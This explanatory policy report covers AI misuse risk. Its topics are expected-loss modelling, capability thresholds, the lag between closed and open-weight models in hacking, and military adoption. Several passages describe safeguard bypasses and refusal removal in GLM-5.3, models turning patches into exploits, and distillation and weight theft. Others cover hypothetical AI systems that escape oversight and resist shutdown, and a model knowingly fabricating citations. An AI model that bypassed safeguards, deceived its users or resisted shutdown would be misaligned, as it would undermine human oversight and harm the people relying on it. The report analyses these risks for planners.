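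With AI, there is good reason to expect the factors to move together. If a highly capable model became freely available, more people would attempt attacks and more of their attempts would succeed. Suppose the hospital planner thinks the first and third rows of the table are equally likely. Her expected loss is the average of $100 million and $600 million, which is $350 million. If she averages the attempts (15) and the success rates (10%) before multiplying, she gets only $300 million. She can avoid this error by calculating the loss in each case before averaging. The National Research Council accepts that analysts can in principle handle dependence between the factors this way.

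The council sees no such simple remedy for feedbacks, where a decision about one factor changes another. Feedbacks occur even with floods, since better flood protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, so the damage is greater when the protection fails. A hospital with excellent AI defences might likewise connect more of its equipment to the network.

Cox also objects that risks estimated with the formula cannot simply be added together. If a gang has time to attack only one of two hospitals, adding the two hospitals' risks may count the same attempt twice. Another objection is that a ranking of risks does not show planners where to spend money. Suppose $10 million would cut a $100 million risk by 5% or a $40 million risk by half. Spending it on the smaller risk is better, because that saves $20 million rather than $5 million. Cox also considers the numbers themselves subjective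 and ambiguous. An expert who puts the threat at 0.3 may mean the chance of an attack anywhere in the country, or the chance of an attack on one particular hospital with its present defences.

### Attackers who respond to defences

Unlike floods, attackers can choose their targets. Suppose the criminals in the hospital example could instead attack power companies, where each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a successful attack causes a $250 million loss. They prefer hospitals, because an attempt there does $30 million of damage on average, compared with $25 million at a power company. The government can either spend its whole budget on hospitals, cutting the success rate there from 15% to 5%, or split it between the two, cutting the rate to 11% at hospitals and 8% at power companies.

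A planner who assumes that all 20 attempts will still be aimed at hospitals will concentrate the budget on hospitals and expect the annual loss to fall from $600 million to $200 million. The criminals will then switch to power companies and do $500 million of damage. If she divides the budget instead, they will stay with hospitals and do $440 million. Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly.

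An attacker may also learn things the defender does not know. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine a terrorist choosing between two attacks, each of which would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. Both sides know that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. The defender can protect heavily against one, reducing the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing them to 200,000. A conventional analysis recommends protecting heavily against B because it looks better to the attacker.

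But suppose the attacker can investigate B beforehand and learn for certain whether it will work. There is a 60% chance that he finds it will and uses it, and a 40% chance that he finds it won't and tries A instead. Heavy protection against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while light protection against both saves 576,000. If the attacker's research cannot tell him much, heavy protection against B is the better choice. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can find out. AI probably makes this problem worse, because it speeds up reconnaissance and lets an attacker examine many targets before choosing one.

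Secrecy would not help in that example, because the attacker never sees the defender's analysis. It would help in another of Brown and Cox's examples, where the attacker learns how the defender ranks possible attacks and avoids those at the top, expecting the defender to be ready for them. As a result, the attacks ranked as most likely never happen.

Brown and Cox were replying to Ezell and colleagues, who had defended expected loss as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk and saw no fundamental difference between probabilities of terrorism and those of natural hazards or engineering failures. Who is right probably depends on the attacker. Many criminals send the same malicious email to thousands of organisations and exploit whoever opens it, so past attack rates are a reasonable guide to next year's. A hostile state that wants to disable hospitals during a war will study their defences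 first, so a fixed probability is a poor guide to its choices. Two-level models are also limited, because they require the defender to know what the attacker wants. When the attacker's probabilities are unknown, Brown and Cox suggest listing the plausible ones and choosing the defence that does least badly in the worst case.

### The 2010 review of the Department of Homeland Security

Congress asked the National Research Council to examine the department's risk analysis, and the council's committee studied six models and methods closely. The committee considered the three factors a sound way to break a risk into parts and organise information, but it found multiplying them inadequate for calculating terrorism risk, partly for the reasons Cox had given. It judged the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be near the state of the art. It found no other method adequate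 for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested whether the results were valid and reliable.

The committee also objected to false precision. In a demonstration using notional data for central Chicago, a security index rose from 52.48 to 68.78, and officials described this as "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The committee could not tell whether this meant 31% fewer deaths, 31% less damage or something else. If the scores were accurate only to within 20%, the true values could have been 63 before and 55 after, which would mean security had got worse.

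The Federal Emergency Management Agency had already tried to rely less on guesses about attackers by cutting the weight it gave to threat in some of its grant programmes from 0.20 to 0.10. This makes the results steadier but slower to respond if the threat changes, as it might when a new AI model appears. The committee saw no easy way to include new kinds of attack. Experts must make more subjective assumptions when they judge something they have never observed, and a long list of speculative attacks can add more uncertainty than insight.

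The review is sixteen years old, so it does not show how good the department's methods are today. But its criticism of the formula does not depend on when it was written, and it applies at least as strongly to AI.

### Modelling an attack step by step

Experts may find it easier to judge a single step of an attack than the whole attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the research group SaferAI, uses this approach. The modellers first choose a set of attack scenarios and estimate the risk of each without AI. They do this with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' tactics and techniques.

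They then estimate how AI would change the figures, using scores on two benchmarks as indicators of a model's ability. Cybench consists of problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench tests whether a model can find, exploit and fix flaws in real software. Finally, they join the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones leading to it. They draw many random samples from the network to compare the expected harm with and without AI, and to see which tactics AI helps most.

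The steps matter because an attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose the attack on a hospital has five independent steps and each succeeds 55% of the time. The whole attack succeeds about 5% of the time, as in the first row of the table. If AI raises the success rate of every step to 68%, the whole attack succeeds about 15% of the time. If AI instead makes one step certain to succeed and doesn't help with the other four, the overall rate rises only to 9%. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws and useless at everything else may therefore add less risk than one that is fairly good at every step.

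A Bayesian network can also account for some of the correlations that worried Cox, because a single variable, such as the attacker's skill, can affect several steps at once. But the modellers would have to add for themselves the possibility that an attacker who meets a strong defence goes elsewhere.

The hardest part is converting a benchmark score into a probability. Nobody has records of how often real attackers succeed with models at each level of Cybench score, so the modellers rely on estimates. They also use language models to produce some of the values automatically, which is much faster but cannot supply the missing records. Once AI models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, a risk model that depends on it won't reflect further gains in their abilities.

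Adding more steps does not necessarily improve the result. The National Research Council found that the Department of Homeland Security's very detailed model of biological terrorism needed many more expert estimates than the limited knowledge of the subject could support. The model was also too complex for anyone to check properly. SaferAI's method is more promising for cyberattacks, which are common enough to provide data for many of the steps, than for biological attacks, which are very rare.

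### Using thresholds instead of estimates

Many developers set a threshold in advance instead of estimating expected harm. They then test whether a model has reached it and, if it has, add safeguards or stop.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets thresholds based on where a model is deployed, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. "Red lines" mark intolerable outcomes, and "yellow lines" mark threat scenarios that could lead to them. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine use with monitoring, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and those in the red zone require developers to suspend work or deployment. The tests cover deception and self-replication as well as cyberattacks and biology, so the threat can come from the model itself or from a human attacker. This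 is an advantage over a formula designed around an outside attacker. But the analysis does not estimate how often an attack will happen or how much harm it will do, so a planner cannot use it to compare AI with other dangers.

The laboratory evaluated 18 models available by July 2025 and found none in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. The cyber result is now out of date, given newer models' results in British tests in 2026. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and it said that further assessment would require detailed threat modelling. Test scores alone could not establish who would use the models, how, or against whom.

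Western developers have similar policies, with thresholds such as OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' policies with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company defines its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. As a hypothetical example, a company could promise to keep the chance of its model causing more than 1,000 deaths below one in 10,000 per year. Every company scored below 25% on this criterion. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

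One reasonable argument for leaving the numbers out is that a company can test whether its model can write an attack program but can only guess how many people will try to use it for that. Combining a precise tolerance with a wild guess about the risk might produce the same false confidence as the Chicago index. Stelling and colleagues reply that a company which states no tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders cannot easily examine it. They also point out that a stated tolerance makes it obvious when a company lowers its standards, which is a good reason to state one even if nobody can yet measure the risk accurately. Several companies instead judge risk relative to their competitors, which would allow the whole industry to become less careful together.

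The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. These figures depend partly on judgement. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, took their criteria from a framework they consider ideal. They assessed what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do. Companies also revise their policies, so the scores may have changed. The finding about tolerance is more robust, because readers can check whether a policy contains a number.

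Vague thresholds matter more now that laws refer to these policies. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. It is unclear what would count as a violation, and a promise to keep risk "acceptable" would be especially hard to enforce.

### How a planner's view of AI changes the estimate

Two planners can agree on the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula and on every test result and still reach very different estimates, because they disagree about what AI is. The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held workshops with more than 300 participants, and the resulting study sorts the main opinions into three views. It uses the formula as a heuristic to organise its discussion and warns against treating it as a literal equation.

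On the "mirage" view, AI is overhyped and its limitations will persist. Supporters of this view compare AI to cryptocurrencies and to earlier AI booms that ended in disappointment. A hospital planner who took this view would leave her estimate near $100 million a year and worry more about wasting money on AI security products that don't work. The view is now hard to defend for cyberattacks, because models have completed long simulated intrusions, but easier to defend for biology, where the trial with novices was inconclusive.

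On the "normal technology" view, AI is powerful, but its effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it, as electricity's did. The human attacker remains the source of the threat. A planner with this view would expect something like the last two rows of the table, with the loss rising to $600 million and then falling to $240 million as defences spread. The federation's companion booklet suggests that this could take a couple of decades. If hospitals adopted AI more slowly than criminals did, the loss could stay at the higher figure for years.

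On the "autonomous power" view, AI systems may become much more capable than people and act on their own. Supporters point to rapid progress in software engineering and to theoretical arguments that a system with almost any ambitious goal would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The formula works badly here because the planner could not estimate threat and vulnerability separately. A weakness in human oversight could let a system escape control and become the threat. Past attack rates would also help little, because they count attacks by people.

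She could try to combine the three views by giving each a weight. Suppose she gives 25% to the mirage view, with a loss of $100 million a year, and 65% to the normal technology view, with a loss of $240 million. She gives the remaining 10% to the autonomous power view and, for lack of a better figure, puts the loss at $5 billion. Her combined estimate is $681 million a year. Nearly three-quarters of that comes from the autonomous power view, which has the least weight and the least evidence for its loss figure. If she moved half of that view's 10% to the normal technology view, the estimate would fall by about a third.

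The federation's study concentrates on the normal technology and autonomous power views because they show the global risks most clearly. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but a planner who estimated their size the same way would omit the view that lowers the estimate. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the study, campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, although the federation states that the conclusions are the authors' own.

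Accidents also fit the formula poorly, because they involve no attacker. The study draws on two theories developed for other dangerous technologies. Normal accident theory holds that in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, small failures will sometimes combine into a disaster before operators can understand what is happening. Research on high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, found that constant vigilance and learning from near misses can keep dangerous systems very safe. A planner who favours the first theory would assign a higher probability to serious accidents, however good the staff, while one who favours the second would want to know how well the hospital or company is run. The federation doubts that such discipline will be easy to maintain when AI systems spread across many organisations, operate faster than people can respond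 and are hard to understand.

The study advises policymakers to state which view they hold, say what evidence would change their minds, and ask whether that evidence is likely to arrive in time to act. It also recommends choosing measures that would still be useful if the view were wrong. Tested backups are a good example for the hospital planner, because a hospital that can restore its records quickly is better off whether the attacker is a person, a person using AI, or an AI system acting alone.

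## How fast dangerous capabilities spread

If only one company has a model that can break into hospital networks, and its public version refuses to do so, the hospital planner can leave her estimate of attacks almost unchanged. She has to raise it once criminals can run a similar model themselves. How soon that happens depends on the capability lag, which is the time between a capability appearing in the leading closed models and in models that others can freely obtain. In 2026, several organisations measured this lag for hacking, and most of their estimates fall between four and seven months.

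### Four routes

A capability can spread when another company or a state develops it independently. A shortage of chips, skilled staff or money slows this, but a fairly small company can now do it. Z.ai of Beijing had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It then made its next model, GLM-5.3, better at finding security flaws by training it on cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). NSPM-11 directs intelligence services to collect more on foreign AI. They can follow chip purchases, new data centres, hiring and published research, but they will find it much harder to learn what an unreleased model can do, and a military laboratory may never release its models.

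Open-weight release is the easiest route to observe, because the developer announces it and anyone can test the result. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own servers. But nobody can see what other people do with their copies. The main limit on this route is the developer's own decision about whether and when to release the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first.

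Safeguards do little once a model's weights are released. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers also removed the model's refusals by editing its weights, and that it could still do most of its normal tasks.

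Theft can eliminate the lag, since a thief who copies the weights has the same model as its developer, perhaps before its release. Developers can slow thieves down by giving fewer people and machines access to the weights, limiting how much data can leave the network, and monitoring staff. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. A spy would keep the theft secret, and an intelligence service that used a stolen model sparingly might leave no sign that the model, rather than its own hackers, had done the work. Planners can therefore use published lags to estimate when criminals will have a capability, but these lags are little help in estimating when a hostile state will have it.

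The remaining route is distillation, in which a copier opens accounts with a closed model's developer, asks the model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Developers can slow this down by closing suspicious accounts and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. They also see the traffic, so intelligence services depend on them to report it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, though outsiders cannot check those figures.

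Developers who distill a closed model cannot collect answers that it refuses to give. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much weaker at hacking than the leading American models. If so, a developer whose model refuses advanced cyber requests also slows its imitators.

### Measuring the lag

Testers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tasks, finding the closed model whose results an open one matches, and counting the months between their releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two Chinese models. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the 32-step network attack that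 Claude Mythos Preview had completed in April, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

DeepSeek's model did worse on the network attack than that range suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking, so it lagged by more than seven months on this test. The institute gives its network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stops partway lacks hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long task.

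CAISI compares models across many subjects at once, using a method from educational testing. It assumes that each model *i* has a capability level θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose level equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the levels and difficulties that best fit the results, then converts the levels to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, CAISI scored the model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

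That evaluation put DeepSeek about eight months behind, whereas the company's own results implied two. A developer can choose tests that suit its model, and the model may have seen public test questions in training. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public. *How far behind are open models* also finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testers may overstate the gap if they use outside hosting companies that run the open models badly. CAISI avoided this by running the model itself, and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

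*Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements from the American research institute Epoch AI, gives shorter lags for general ability than CAISI does. It reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on Epoch AI's combined index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking, however, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than CAISI does. The Straits Times reports CAISI's estimate in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

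| Measured by | Published | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | Leading models, on average | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Leading models since January, on average | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
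| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, in The Straits Times | September 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap in ability between closed and open models has stayed about the same or grown slightly, even though the lag has shortened and criminals now wait less time for any given capability. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could handle was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a lag of six to ten months meant that closed models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open ones could. At AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

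The lag also depends on how reliable the capability has to be. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten runs, about three months after a model first did so. But it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It also never managed to run arbitrary code on the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. For a criminal who can keep trying, the three-month lag matters more than the averages.

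GLM-5.3, an open model, came closer to the frontier in August. In Anthropic's tests it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference too small to show which model is better at the task. UK AISI had warned in July that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jump by closed models. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 had repeated at least part of it.

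Models' memory of their training data may inflate such results. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular, in which the model had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Code that the model remembered contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. The model might do worse on software that no model has seen, such as a hospital's own.

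None of the cyber figures apply to biology. UK AISI says its tests do not support inferences about other capabilities, and CAISI's results show how much the gap varies by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions, slightly above the 72% scored by Claude Opus 4.6, a model two months older. On a private programming test, DeepSeek scored 44% and Claude 60%. Exam questions are a poor guide to whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but a planner worried about models that give scientific advice should not count on even a four-month lag.

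### How much time defenders have

To estimate how long hospitals have to prepare, the planner can add any early access to the lag and subtract the time that patching takes:

Time left = capability lag + early access − time needed to patch

Suppose software suppliers get a new closed model one month before its release, and it takes six months from then to find and fix the flaws and install the updates in hospitals. If criminals get the same capability four months after the release, they will have it for a month before hospitals finish updating. If they get it seven months after the release, hospitals will finish two months before criminals have it.

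| Early access | Time needed to patch | Time left with a 4-month lag | Time left with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months | −1 month | 2 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | 0 months | 3 months |
| 1 month | 3 months | 2 months | 5 months |

The published estimates therefore differ too much for her to know whether the hospitals will be ready. A delay such as Z.ai's two weeks would give them only half a month more, whereas halving the patching time would gain them three months. The six-month patching time is also an average. A hospital that needs a year would be exposed for seven months under the shorter lag, and attackers can look for the slowest hospitals.

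### Whether a delay helps defenders

The calculation assumes that defenders use the time well, and some clearly do. Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders finally have a chance to win decisively. The company had previously hoped only to make attacks too expensive for all but the richest attackers.

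When a software fix is published, attackers can study what changed and work out the flaw. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits for eight of the flaws without human help. It also built eight full exploits from 21 Windows patches without access to the source code. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

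Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect users who update slowly (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). That precaution is much weaker if a model can reconstruct the flaw from the fix. Early access can therefore harm slow updaters while it helps everyone else. If a supplier publishes a fix in the first month and a hospital installs it in the sixth, criminals who get a capable open model in the fourth month have two months to exploit a flaw they can reconstruct from the fix. Without early access, they would have had to find the flaw themselves.

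Restricting a model also keeps it from defenders who are not on the list of partners. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, makes this case in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach in July, and he argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Open models are also cheap. UK AISI estimates that a long run on one of its simulated networks costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the older Claude models that they roughly match.

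Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue's argument is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He is probably right about hospitals. Attackers pay the same low prices, and if both sides get a model on the same day, whoever can act on it faster benefits more. Delangue's argument works better for technology companies with their own security engineers. A longer delay would still help hospitals on balance, if someone uses the time to install fixes as well as write them.

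### Export controls as a way to lengthen the lag

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. With fewer chips, Chinese developers should take longer to train a model that matches the American frontier. If controls added two months to a four-month lag, the hospitals in the example would be a month early instead of a month late. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave this argument some support in 2024 when he said his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

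The record since then is mixed. Open models' lag in hacking shortened while the controls were in force, and the strongest open model at hacking came from Z.ai, which the Commerce Department had put on its trade blacklist in January 2025. The controls may still have worked, because the lag might have been even shorter without them. CAISI has found that American frontier models tend to lead Chinese ones by roughly eight months in general ability, which is consistent with the controls having either worked or failed.

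Smuggling weakens export controls, though nobody knows by how much. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. On the same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

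China is also trying to replace American chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Supporters of the controls see such a figure as evidence that China still depends on imports. Opponents reply that the controls guarantee Huawei customers and will lead it to make more chips. Both could be right, in which case the controls would lengthen the lag now but lose their effect later.

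Even well-enforced controls would slow only some of the routes. They make independent development harder and leave a distiller with less computing power for training, although copying a closed model's answers also reduces the computing needed. They do not stop a thief from copying weights. Once a developer has published a model, criminals can rent computers in almost any country to run it, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year. Controls also work slowly, because a company uses the chips it buys this year to train models it releases later. Tighter controls may help against future capabilities, but they will give a planner little extra time to patch against one that already exists.

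## Military advantage and the risk of escalation

A lead of four to seven months over freely available models gives hospitals some time to patch their software. It can also give an army an advantage if the army starts using the new model before its rival has a similar one. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aims to get the latest models to his department within 30 days of their public release. Planners have to judge how much adopting models this quickly would help in a war, and whether it makes a war more likely.

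### How planners judge a military effect

Net assessment compares two sides' long-term strengths and weaknesses as they would interact in competition or war. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015, wanted analysts to do more than count each side's tanks and missiles. His office argued, for example, that American bombers were worth having partly because the Soviet Union would spend heavily on air defences along its long borders to stop them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed in March 2025 and asked for a plan to rebuild it.

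A hypothetical example shows why counting is not enough. Suppose one side attacks with drones that cost $30,000 each, and the other shoots down every one with missiles that cost $1 million each. The defender stops the attack but spends 33 times as much as the attacker. If the defender then develops AI-guided interceptors that cost $5,000 each, the attacker spends six times as much as the defender. A net assessor tries to anticipate several such moves and judge which side can adapt faster. The Pentagon is already planning around these relative costs. The mission of its planned Autonomous Warfare Command includes "winning the cost exchange", according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

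How well an army uses AI may matter more than which model it has. Senior national security figures interviewed for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. The paper comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in faster adoption, but the point is still a good reason not to judge the military balance by model scores.

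Planners also use wargames, in which people play the commanders and leaders on each side. A game can reveal a move nobody had thought of, or show that a plan depends on the enemy's cooperation. It cannot give the probability of a war, because it records only what a few people did in one invented situation.

Real wars provide better evidence, although it goes out of date quickly. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot near the end of an attack. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reported that drones able to steer themselves hit their targets around 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for those flown by hand. A unit could therefore use one or two drones on a target that had previously taken eight or nine. The gain may not last, because an enemy who learns how the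 software recognises a tank can disguise the tank. It also may not carry over to other wars, such as one over Taiwan, which would take place largely at sea and at distances that most small drones cannot fly.

### Four military uses

Intelligence agencies collect far more images and messages than their analysts can examine. Suppose satellites photograph 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are mobile missile launchers. A model recognises 99% of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for launchers. It flags 1,098 vehicles, including 99 launchers, so analysts can check about 1% of the vehicles and miss only one launcher. But 91% of the flagged vehicles are not launchers, and an enemy could use decoys to increase the number of false alarms.

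Language models can also invent evidence. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, cites tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5, now an old model, knowingly fabricated facts and citations. Little is public about how well newer models handle classified material. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

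The main advantage in targeting is speed. An officer who spent ten minutes on each of the 1,098 flagged vehicles would need 183 hours, and the launchers would have moved long before then. At 20 seconds each, he would finish in about six hours but would probably catch few of the mistakes. Yuval Abraham (2024) reported a similar practice in *'Lavender'*, published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that a system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, that officers often took about 20 seconds to approve a target, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

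American targeting doctrine now anticipates a smaller role for people. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Humans currently initiate each action, but a new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This reply is compatible with the chapter because the official described current practice, while the chapter describes possible future systems.

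An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It keeps working when jamming cuts its radio link, and it can react to an incoming missile faster than a person can. Air defence crews have used autonomous modes for decades, and some failures are on record. CNAS recounts that American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, killing three allied airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Failures of a neural network are harder to foresee because engineers cannot inspect it line by line, as they could the Patriot's rules.

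The Pentagon intends to buy many more autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced a new combatant command on 30 September 2026, and it is due to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, called for orders to the services on robotics career fields by 4 December and a nominee for commander by 7 January. The command needs legislation, but the memo said Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

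In nuclear forces, AI could help officers interpret warning data, keep communications working and prepare options for a president. It could provide earlier or clearer warning of an attack, but it could also raise a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the report was wrong. Designers also have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train a system on.

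Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm a year and the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000. Then only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If AI reduces false alarms to one every ten years, about one alarm in 100 is real. Officers who have not seen a false alarm for years may be more likely to believe the next alarm, even though about 99 in 100 are still false.

No government has publicly reported letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. In the United States, a framework accompanying President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security prohibited agencies from removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration has since rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance. However, the defence authorisation act for 2025 still makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for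 positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The American choice to adopt quickly

The central judgement of Hegseth's January strategy, as quoted by CNAS, is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A system is aligned if it pursues the goals its operators intend. The judgement is easiest to defend where an early start brings lasting benefits, such as trained staff and better data, and where mistakes do little harm. But it covers both draft supply plans, where an error takes an afternoon to fix, and air defence batteries, where an error can kill an allied crew.

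President Trump applied this approach more widely on 5 June 2026 with memorandum NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It has four pillars. Adoption means getting the most advanced models to national security staff without delay. Adaptation means using commercial or open-source technology from many suppliers and altering it where necessary. Assurance covers testing and a rule that no company may be able to disable or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's approval. Accountability makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use and bars agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

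Its order to collect more intelligence on foreign AI covers chips, models, military uses and government policies, but has no deadline, although other tasks do. A net assessment needs this information as much as it needs American test results.

| Task | Due | Would outsiders see the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | 3 September 2026 | Probably, as earlier versions are public |
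| Issue a policy on AI in national security systems | 3 September 2026 | Not necessarily |
| Issue a classified annex | 3 September 2026 | No |
| Speed up procurement of the newest models | 3 October 2026 | Partly, through contracts |
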